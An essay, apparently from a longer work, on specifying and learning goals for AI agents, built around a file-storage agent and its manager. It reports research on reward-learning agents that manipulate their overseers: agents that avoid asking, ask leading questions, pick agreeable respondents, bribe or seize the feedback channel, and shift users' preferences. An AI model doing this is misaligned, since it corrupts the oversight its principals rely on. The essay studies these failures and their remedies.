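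Rohin Shah's *Do what I mean vs do what I say* gives a more general definition. A system does what people say if it optimises a goal they have written down. It does what they mean if it treats the goal as a latent variable, one it can't observe and has to infer. One method, inverse reward design, treats the written goal as evidence about the true one. If the manager sets the target "free as many gigabytes as possible", the agent could reason that the manager was probably thinking of finished projects, and that the target may be a poor guide to live ones.

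Shah also advised against asking an AI to optimise general, long-term preferences without a way to say "actually, stop, I changed my mind". Someone who asks an AI to protect nature usually means that it should take steps now, avoid anything drastic that would conflict with other things they care about, and defer to them if they change their mind. Shah accepted that the definition doesn't guarantee this, but thought that a system could behave this way if it was uncertain about its goal and couldn't observe it directly. The definition also doesn't guarantee that such a system would infer the right goal, just as Wittgenstein's pupil inferred the wrong rule when he couldn't observe the one that was meant.

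### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

An agent can also correctly infer what its principal meant and still not do it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever future its user specifies. If a user whose mother is inside a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, the device may throw her out. The device also has a regret button and avoids futures in which the user presses it. In one version, a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button.

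Some people replied that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand the wish. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that it might, but argued that this wouldn't make it safe, because the genie "knows but doesn't care". Programmers have to write the machine's first goal before it can understand what they meant by it. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the machine may later become clever enough to see the mistake, but correcting it won't serve the goal it already has. Telling the machine to become friendly once it knows what "friendly" means doesn't solve this, because someone has to code that instruction too, before the machine can understand it. This is the regress of interpretation again, and Bensinger's machine has no shared practice that could stop it.

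Language models have weakened this part of the argument. They learn a great deal about what people mean by "friendly" or "finished" before developers train them to follow instructions, so developers can use that understanding to shape the models' behaviour. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

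Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected two separate things to be hard: specifying a goal that matches ordinary human judgment, and getting a machine to pursue it. He thought GPT-4 showed that the first was easier than they had suggested, because it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and would say which was which when asked. He did not claim that it cared about human values, but he stressed that it carried out intended instructions rather than merely predicting them. That is some evidence about what the model is inclined to do as well as what it understands, at least in everyday tasks. One critic replied that a more powerful system needs a more exact goal, so human-level judgment may be too rough a guide for one that optimises far harder than any human could.

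Barnett seems right about much of the old worry. A machine can learn what ordinary requests mean, and AI could do this early enough for developers to use it. This helps less in situations so new that people have no shared practice for AI to learn from. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly even if it wanted to follow instructions and did not take them too literally.

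Bensinger's distinction also applies here. Training may reward an agent for finishing quickly or pleasing its overseer as well as for doing what people mean, and understanding the manager doesn't determine which of these the agent will pursue.

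## Do the principals know what they want?

Even an agent that understands every word the manager says and sincerely tries to help can learn what the manager wants only if the manager wants something definite. When the agent asks whether to move large files from live projects, the manager may be thinking about this for the first time, and the reply may depend on how the agent worded the question.

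People often leave things out when they say what they want. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how people interact with robots, told Quanta Magazine that most people would ask a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But a car careful enough to avoid every possible collision goes slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. The passengers presumably disliked being sick all along but hadn't mentioned it. More awkwardly, psychologists have found that people sometimes form a preference only when someone asks for it.

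### Two bets, two answers

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Participants considered pairs of bets like this one, played with chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, 1 time in 12 | +9 chips |
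| Long shot | 79 chips, 2 times in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | +9 chips |

Participants first chose whether they would rather play a safe bet or a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

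People who reverse their preferences can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at 10 chips and the long shot at 15. An experimenter sells them the long shot for 15 chips, swaps it for the safe bet and buys that back for 10. The person has lost 5 chips and holds no bet, so the experimenter can repeat the trades. Some participants kept to their answers even though this exposed them to such repeated losses.

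The likely reason is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they focus more on the chances of winning. In another experiment, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, which are harder to price.

*Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments that two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They offered stronger incentives, let people say they had no preference and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, two later studies, one of them co-written by Grether, eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to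 be consistent, but a manager who clears out a drive once every few years gets no such practice. It is also unclear whether people who learn to be consistent discover an existing preference or settle on a new one.

Reversals also occur outside gambling. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues suggested that people who choose tend to go by the most important consideration, which is easy to justify, while people who fill in a number must weigh the considerations against each other.

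The agent on the drive could get opposite instructions in this way. If it asks, "Should I protect live projects or save money?", the manager may say to protect the projects. If it asks how much money would make up for one team losing a morning's work, the manager may name a sum small enough to justify moving the files.

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences on the spot when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. He and two colleagues had compared the designer of a survey about such options to an architect who helps people build a defensible view, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one.

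### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The agent could ask the manager for reasons and check whether they fit the answer, but people can give reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give each person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

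Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% when the researchers included swaps that participants mentioned later. For many of the swaps they missed, participants explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. The researchers called this effect choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes a later experiment in which 60 people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones.

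Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, turned to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with statements on matters such as government surveillance of email. They then used a glued slip of paper to reverse two of the statements without changing the ratings. When participants read their answers aloud and explained them, 69% missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an end point of the nine-point scale.

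Voting intentions were more stable in Argentina, where Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar survey before the 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). In the online version, participants did not ask to correct 55% of the reversed answers. The researchers then told them that their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, which was not significantly different from the 3.9% in a control group whose answers had not been altered. Participants were also less confident in reversed answers than in their own, even when they let the reversed ones stand.

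In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that many people notice the swap and say nothing. They tested 64 people on computers and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. With colour photographs, participants reported 56% of swaps at once and later identified 83% of those they hadn't reported. With faces, they reported 60% at once and later identified 29% of the rest. Participants' pupils widened even for swaps they hadn't mentioned. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swap was part of the experiment. People may keep quiet for different reasons when a person performs the trick, but Grassi and colleagues see no reason why they would keep quiet only on computers.

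If they are right, people know their own choices better than the earlier experiments suggested, but this doesn't help the agent much. Suppose it wrongly reports, "As you asked, I'm including the live projects." The manager may suspect a mistake, assume the mistake was their own and explain why the plan makes sense. The agent would then have a reason for an instruction the manager never gave. It could reduce this risk by quoting the manager's original words.

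### Preferences that last

Many preferences last, and asking about them can work well. The evidence is especially extensive for people's willingness to take risks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures of it. People's reports of their willingness to take risks, and of how often they took them, were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks designed to measure risk-taking. Stability also varied with age and the kind of risk, and different measures agreed poorly with each other.

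Pedroni (2017) also found that people's risk preferences varied with the method used to measure them, partly because people used different strategies to decide. The paper suggested that people may construct these preferences when asked. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How People Know Their Risk Preferences* notes that people's statements about their risk preferences are generally more consistent with each other than their choices in experiments are, and better at predicting behaviour.

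This is encouraging for an agent that asks questions. A manager may answer "How careful are you usually with other teams' files?" more consistently than a question about an invented choice between two storage plans, though the answer will be too general to settle some cases. The agent can probably rely most on answers about decisions the manager has made before and seen the consequences of.

### Gaps in an agreement

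Even a manager with firm preferences couldn't list in advance what they would want in every case. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party should do and receive in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that a reward function is like a contract, and that both are almost always incomplete. Contracts have gaps because people fail to foresee some circumstances, and because covering others would take too much effort or depend on facts that a court couldn't check. People may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

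Gaps in a contract can also distort the work it does cover. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Economists have shown that weakening the incentive for measurable work can be better. Likewise, an agent that earns a large reward for each gigabyte it frees may serve the manager worse than an agent that earns a smaller one.

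Human agreements work despite their gaps. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from earlier AI safety research, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention it. The worker knows that the community would blame them for breaking it, and that a court or their employer might make them pay. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Implied terms also protect the worker, who doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

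It is less obvious what would fill the gaps for an AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that writing a community's norms into an AI would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. For example, if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred. They proposed that an AI should learn to predict how a community would judge an action, and count predicted disapproval as a loss. This was a long way off in 2018, but language models can now predict many ordinary judgments.

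Besides making their judgments predictable, courts and employers can settle disputes whose outcome nobody could have predicted, and they can impose penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged that outside penalties such as lost pay are hard to apply to an AI, and left open whether AI would need its own institutions to resolve ambiguity. An office could set up a modest institution of this kind by having a records officer rule on doubtful files and letting later agents consult the rulings.

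### Questions with no fixed answer

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants, has written about situations he calls morally underdefined. In these situations, people's values don't determine an answer, and their reply may depend on how someone phrases the question. An agent that can predict the reply to each phrasing chooses the reply when it chooses its words, even if it doesn't want to manipulate anyone.

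This also undermines the calculation of what an answer is worth, which assumes that the manager already has a goal for the answer to reveal. Suppose the manager's answer depends only on how the question is worded, whatever the agent takes the goal to be. The reply is then equally likely under A and B, so their odds stay at 5 to 3, just as they would after an approval from a manager who isn't looking.

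Armstrong attributes a possible solution to Rohin Shah. A well-motivated AI would explain the options and their consequences and ask people what they prefer. If the answer depended on the phrasing, the AI would ask people how they would want to be asked.

Suppose the manager would protect the live projects if the agent asked for a choice, but would move the files if it asked for a price. The agent explains this and asks which question the manager prefers. The manager can now see that picking the question means picking the result. If they had no settled view about the result, they may have none about the question either, and their reply may again depend on the wording. Asking them how to word that second question could raise the same problem.

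Moving up a level, to ask people how they want to decide, helps if they have firmer views about that than about the decision itself. The manager might say, "Always tell me what it does to the team before you tell me what it saves," without knowing which result this would favour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that robots could learn people's "meta-preferences", which Quanta Magazine describes as preferences about which ways of changing a preference are acceptable. If the manager gives the same answer about method however the agent words the question, the agent doesn't need to move up another level.

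The manager can also end the regress by making a decision. Once they have seen both questions and noticed that their answers conflict, they can choose knowing the relevant facts. The agent then has an instruction that the manager understands and is likely to stand by. Like the architect in Slovic's comparison, it has helped build a preference rather than discover an earlier one.

Armstrong was more worried about how an AI would know when to do this. A robot that asks "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually wasting people's time, but the question is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. One could tell the AI to move up a level whenever it could steer people to any answer, but a very capable AI might be able to do that with almost every question, including trivial ones. It would already have to know a good deal about what people value to pick out the important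 questions.

One reader replied that a person could help an alien without knowing everything the alien would want on reflection. She would first learn how the alien thinks, and be very cautious until she had. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted this because he thought she would read human assumptions into the alien's behaviour. An AI trained on human writing starts with much more relevant knowledge than she would have. Armstrong agreed that an AI doesn't need to know all human values in advance, only enough to work out the rest as needed. He suggested combining questions with other ways of learning about values, so that each improves the other.

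### When principals disagree

A group may have no fixed answer even if each member has one. Suppose the agent on the drive has three principals: the manager who uses it, the manager's employer and the company that developed the agent. The manager needs space this week. The employer mainly wants people to be able to find old records. The developer prefers that the agent remove only surplus copies, and least wants it to judge which projects have finished.

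| Principal | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | A, free space | B, archive finished projects | C, remove duplicates |
| Employer | B, archive finished projects | C, remove duplicates | A, free space |
| Developer | C, remove duplicates | A, free space | B, archive finished projects |

The manager and the developer prefer A to B, the manager and the employer prefer B to C, and the employer and the developer prefer C to A. These preferences form a majority cycle, so whichever option the agent chooses, two of its three principals would prefer another.

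The agent could ask them to vote on two of the goals and then put the winner against the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever goal it leaves until last will win, so the result again depends on how the agent asks, although nobody has changed their mind.

Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because each of the three goals gets three points. Asking how strongly each principal feels could break the tie, but only if they measure strength on the same scale. Each principal could also gain by exaggerating.

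If three people ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. No cycle can occur if some option is nobody's last choice, so looking for a compromise might help the agent. For example, archiving finished projects after warning their former teams might satisfy both the employer and the developer.

No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it follows any unanimous preference, compares two options using only how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person decide everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that a society has to make collective judgments about which values to pursue, and that an AI will inevitably be misaligned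 with some people's values.

Someone therefore needs the authority to decide. In the economics of incomplete contracts, control over an asset should go to the party whose decisions not covered by the contract most affect its value. For the drive, this could be the manager, who knows the projects. AI developers publish rules about whose instructions take priority. Such rules end the cycle, but they can produce odd results. Suppose the employer and the developer can each forbid one goal, and the manager chooses from what remains. If the employer forbids A and the developer forbids B, only C remains, which is the manager's last choice.

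### Following the norms of a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they think alignment research relies too much on preferences. They question whether preferences adequately represent human values, and whether being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible. They argue that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

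The agent working on the drive could consider what a good storage administrator would do. An administrator would probably warn a team before moving files it was using, whether the manager wanted A or B, so the agent could handle the live project's file responsibly without knowing which goal the manager had.

This view also changes how to interpret training data. When a person marks one of two chatbot answers as better, developers usually treat the choice as a preference. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see it as a judgment that the answer is good of its kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had made the related point that some preferences result from people's expectations about how their community will respond.

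Their work also suggests objections. If norms are too varied and dependent on context to write down, then a standard for storage administrators will have gaps, just as a contract does. The people negotiating the standard may be in a majority cycle, like the manager, the employer and the developer, although negotiators can give reasons and propose new options. Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticises current training for fixing people's preferences at the time of data collection, and training on a fixed set of role norms would have the same weakness.

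A defender of preferences could add that a standard suits typical cases, but principals sometimes have good reasons to depart from it. Suppose the manager plans to cancel the live projects on Friday and hasn't told anyone yet. An agent that followed the administrator's standard would warn the team that its files were about to move to slow storage, and the team might guess the manager's plan.

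## Would an agent that is unsure of its goal want a true answer?

An agent may do better by its own criteria if it never hears its manager's answer, even when the manager has a settled goal and is ready to state it truthfully. An agent that learns its goal while working already has a goal, even if it is only a mixture of candidates. It uses that goal to decide whether to ask, whom to ask and how to word the question. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, worked out when this leads an agent to interfere with its own learning.

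### Cake or death

In Armstrong's example, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard, an agent gives equal probability to two utility functions. One gives a point for each cake the agent bakes, and the other gives a point for each death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which utility function is right without losing any points, and it will fully believe the answer.

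The post *Cake, or death!* gives a formula for an agent that learns its values:

value of action *a* = sum over worlds *w* of P(*w* | *e*, *a*) × [sum over *u* of *u*(*w*) × P(C(*u*) | *w*)]

Here *e* is the evidence so far, and C(*u*) means that utility function *u* is correct. The agent scores each possible world with each utility function, weights the scores by how likely each function is to be correct in that world, and weights the result by how likely the world is.

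If the agent asks and hears "cake", it bakes one cake. If it asks and hears "death", it causes three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it also causes three deaths, because they are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its mixed goal, while a cake is worth only 0.5.

A small change to the formula stops the agent from asking. Suppose its designers replace P(C(*u*) | *w*) with P(C(*u*) | *e*, *a*), the probability that *u* is correct given the evidence and the action. This is 0.5 for both functions, because the agent doesn't know what the programmer will say. The agent therefore judges its future actions by its present values, and it values a cake at 0.5 even in the world where the programmer has just told it that cake is right. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

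With the original formula, the agent values the cake at 1 in the world where the answer is "cake", and the three deaths at 3 in the world where the answer is "death". Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is 0.5 more than the best it can expect without asking, so it asks. That difference is the ordinary value of information.

But the agent may be able to predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake", but its probabilities for the two goals change only when it hears the words. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves the agent with its mixed goal and leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. A child does much the same when they take a biscuit without asking because they know a parent would forbid it.

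| How the agent treats the answer | Asking | Not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the future by its present mixed goal | 1 | 1.5 |
| Treats the answer as evidence about the correct goal | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but foresees "cake" and learns only on hearing it | 1 | 1.5 |
| Foresees "cake" and learns from that at once | 1 | 1 |

In the last case the agent is already sure that cake is right, so it bakes one whether or not it asks.

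The agent working on the project drive could make the same mistake. Suppose freeing space scores 3 if the manager wants A and 0 if the manager wants B, while archiving finished projects scores 1 under B and 0 under A. The agent gives A a probability of 0.625, but it can tell from the manager's emails that the reply would be B. If it learns only from replies, asking is worth 1 and silence is worth 0.625 × 3 = 1.875.

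### No predictable change

Armstrong's remedy is a condition on how the agent learns. For every utility function *u* and every action *a*,

E[P(C(*u*)) after *a*] = P(C(*u*))

In words, no action may change the agent's probability for a goal in a direction the agent can predict. Armstrong called this "conservation of expected ethics", after a similar rule for ordinary evidence. The agent can still learn a lot. A reply may move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent must think the two outcomes equally likely. If it knows the reply will be "cake", its probability should already be 1.

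The condition also prevents the opposite fault, in which the agent is too eager for an answer. Without the condition, if the agent could make three cakes but cause only one death, and it foresaw the answer "cake", Armstrong expected it to scheme to get that answer and to give up some utility for it.

A reader of the post objected that the problem comes from defining possible worlds poorly. The reader argued that in standard decision theory, a world specifies what would happen under each of the agent's strategies, including those it doesn't choose. Even if the agent stays silent, it is in either a world where the programmer would have said "cake" or one where the programmer would have said "death". An agent that foresees "cake" knows which world it is in and has no reason to stay silent. Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens, so silence puts the agent in a third world where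 the choice between cake and death remains unsettled.

The reader seems right that an agent built this way would avoid the problem, but that is because its designers tied the correct goal to what the programmer would say, which is one way to satisfy Armstrong's condition. The problem would return if they instead tied it to what the programmer has said, perhaps because a machine can check a recorded reply more easily.

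A similar exchange followed a later post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. One reader argued that learning values is like learning anything else. Just as a scientist doesn't arrange an experiment to confirm a favourite theory, a sensible learner wouldn't tamper with the evidence about what it should value, because that would only leave it more uncertain. Another reader replied that this works only if the agent can't affect whatever defines its goal. Engineers building an early AI may find it much easier to define the goal as whatever the programmers type into a certain field, and the AI can affect what they type.

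### News about facts and values together

Armstrong found a gap in the condition by changing the example. The agent now knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it has to act. It still gives cake and death equal probability, so it plans to make three of whichever is easier, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

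Then the agent gets the chance to learn from a reliable source that the moral option is the hard one. If it listens, it will produce one hard item and score 1, so it would rather not listen. If it expected to hear that the easy option was the moral one, it would score 3 and be very eager to ask.

The agent's probabilities for cake and death stay at 0.5 each whether or not it listens to the news, so the condition holds, but the agent still avoids the truth. This is known as the "ultra-sophisticated" version of cake or death. An ordinary learner might also be disappointed to hear that its task was hard, but it would gain nothing by not listening, because the task would be just as hard.

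To close the gap, Armstrong required the condition to hold given any fact *h*:

E[P(C(*u*) | *h*) after *a*] = P(C(*u*) | *h*)

Suppose *h* is "death is easy". An agent that will hear that the moral option is the hard one must give a probability of 0 to death being moral if *h* is true. The stronger condition requires it to do so whether or not it listens, so it gains nothing by not listening. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

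### Choosing the person and the question

Another version gives the agent a choice of people to ask. Happy Harry will say "cake" and Gory Gertrude will say "death". Death is still easier to produce, so an agent that accepts whichever answer it gets will go to Gertrude. Telling the agent to ask someone at random doesn't solve this, even if there are 100 Harrys and only one Gertrude, because the agent also creates the next generation of 1,000 people and chooses how many of them are Harrys and how many are Gertrudes. If it makes them all Gertrudes, the chance that a random person says "death" rises from about 1% to 91%. The agent can also refuse to ask anyone, or remove its ability to learn.

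Armstrong suggested that an agent that talks to one manager could influence the answer more subtly, by waiting until the manager was tired, using ambiguous words or asking leading questions. It could also choose examples that favour the answer it wants. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train towards one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalise from simple cases could present whichever one is more likely to produce that answer. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten the manager, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

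Whether a leading question raises the agent's score depends on how the agent interprets the reply. Suppose the agent working on the drive can either ask neutrally and get a truthful answer, or ask, "These files are slowing the drive down. Shall I move them?" A manager who wants A always says yes to the leading question, and one who wants B says yes three times in four. As before, the agent scores 3 for serving A and 1 for serving B.

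| How the agent interprets "yes" | Expected score, neutral question | Expected score, leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Allows for how it asked | 2.25 | 1.97 |

If the agent that takes "yes" at face value asks the leading question, it expects to hear "yes" 91% of the time, and to be serving A whenever it does. It therefore rates the leading question as better, though the manager actually gets only 1.97. The other agent uses Bayes' rule and knows that many managers who want B would also have said yes, so a "yes" raises its probability for A only from 0.625 to 0.69. Because the leading question is less informative for this agent, it asks neutrally. An agent doesn't need a rule against leading questions if it correctly models how its wording affects the reply, and if its goal is what the manager wanted before it asked.

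### Rigging and influencing

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, built a general theory of these cases. "Online" means that the agent learns its reward function while acting on it. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed.

A process is riggable if the agent can change, through its own choices, which reward function it will learn on average. It is influenceable if the result can't be explained as the agent learning facts about its environment. In an uninfluenceable process,

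P(*R* | *h*) = sum over environments μ of P(*R* | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

where *R* is a reward function and *h* is now the agent's history. The environment settles which reward function is correct (or how likely each is to be correct), and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in.

The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child learns the same way in every case, but whether the child can rig or influence that learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

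| What the child believes | Riggable? | Influenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | No | No |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |

If the parents agree, the correct career is settled before the child asks, and either parent can tell the child what it is. If the child knows that they disagree and how, choosing a parent means choosing a career. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent it asks, so its choice of parent can't change the odds. But suppose the mother would in fact say banker and the father doctor. The correct career then depends on which parent the child asks, and nothing in the environment settles it beforehand.

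Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give an example where this is harmful. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

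Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse is true in a weaker sense, because for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that leads to the same behaviour. This equivalent process can have strange rewards. For the child with independent parents, the correct reward when both would say banker is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The chess player still loses on purpose under the equivalent process, because the behaviour is the same.

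A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to accept a certain loss, meaning a lower reward whichever reward function is correct. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off both rewards. A child who knows that she will say banker and the father will say doctor still asks her, and gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Asking the father would have been better for a banker and better for a doctor. The researchers proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, and that any riggable process will lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

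They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money (for a banker) one step north, a stethoscope (for a doctor) one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They compared an ordinary agent, which learns from the first parent it reaches, with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

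| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each may say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
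| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

An agent that asks a question hasn't necessarily learned anything from the reply. When the ordinary agent knew that the mother would say banker, it walked over to ask her anyway, because it needed her answer before it could count the money in full. In a log, this would look like a conscientious agent checking its instructions, but when the agent knew that both parents would say doctor, it asked neither of them.

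### Making interference pointless

The agent that did better on the grid illustrates a general remedy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had they never turned it on, it can still write a note, but doing so won't help it learn what would otherwise have been there.

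For the agent on the drive, the goal could be whatever the manager would have said in reply to a fixed, neutral question. The designers would have to choose that question in advance, and some managers would give a different answer if it were worded in another reasonable way. The designers would also have to define "asking" and "the manager" precisely enough for a machine. The researchers note that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can change it while it is running, so a safer process requires much more work beforehand.

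Armstrong's 2015 paper has another remedy, which is to compensate the agent for any change of goal. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, its total score becomes

*v* − E(*v* | it changes to *v*) + E(*u* | it keeps *u*)

If the agent expects 3 points from pursuing A and only 1 from pursuing B, it receives 3 − 1 = 2 extra points for switching to B. It expects 3 points either way, so it has no reason to avoid news that would make it switch.

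An agent that is indifferent to changes in its goal also has no reason to find out about them, so Armstrong proposed adding a separate, adjustable preference for learning. Before a change of goal, such an agent would also sacrifice anything it would value later for a tiny gain under its current goal. One reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that this wasn't value learning, because the AI just waits while people give it values, and worried that it wouldn't resist a saboteur. The reply was that the AI would be indifferent only to changes made in an approved way, such as through certain conversations with certain people.

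### Changing what the manager wants

An agent can also get a convenient answer by persuading the manager before it asks. Suppose that for a month it sends the manager daily reports on the cost of storage. A manager who used to want B may come to want A, and will truthfully say so when asked.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, modelled such cases mathematically, with an AI whose actions can change a person's reward function. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates this −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will start showing him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead. The researchers also proved that, when a person has two possible sets of preferences,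 an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change the person if it can then earn more reward per step in the long run than it ever could without changing them.

Short-sighted planning doesn't remove the problem, because clickbait, for example, attracts readers at once and loses their trust only later. Telling the AI to serve the person's original preferences isn't enough either. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Telling the AI to do what the manager would have said at the start has the same drawback. The AI would gain nothing from a month of slanted reports, but it would also ignore a manager who reconsidered after reading an honest one.

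Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person an AI should serve. Each either allowed influence that the person might not want or made the AI too cautious. For example, one allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing.

According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, researchers have long studied how recommender systems can gain by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research should measure how AI changes people's preferences over time and ask which kinds of influence are acceptable. On this view, a clarifying question would count as an influence as well as a source of information.

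Being able to ask can also remove an assistant's reason to manipulate people. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that shares a person's goal but doesn't fully know what it is. If the person chooses whatever brings the best immediate result, the assistant may do best to hide some information from them, because their choice without it reveals what they care about. The paper proves that this incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

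### What trained systems do

A system can learn to steer people without reasoning about its goals if its training rewards it for their reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained partly to earn "Love" reactions. Messages that received this reaction often included affectionate goodbyes, and the model began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!". The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version trained with the most weight on these reactions.

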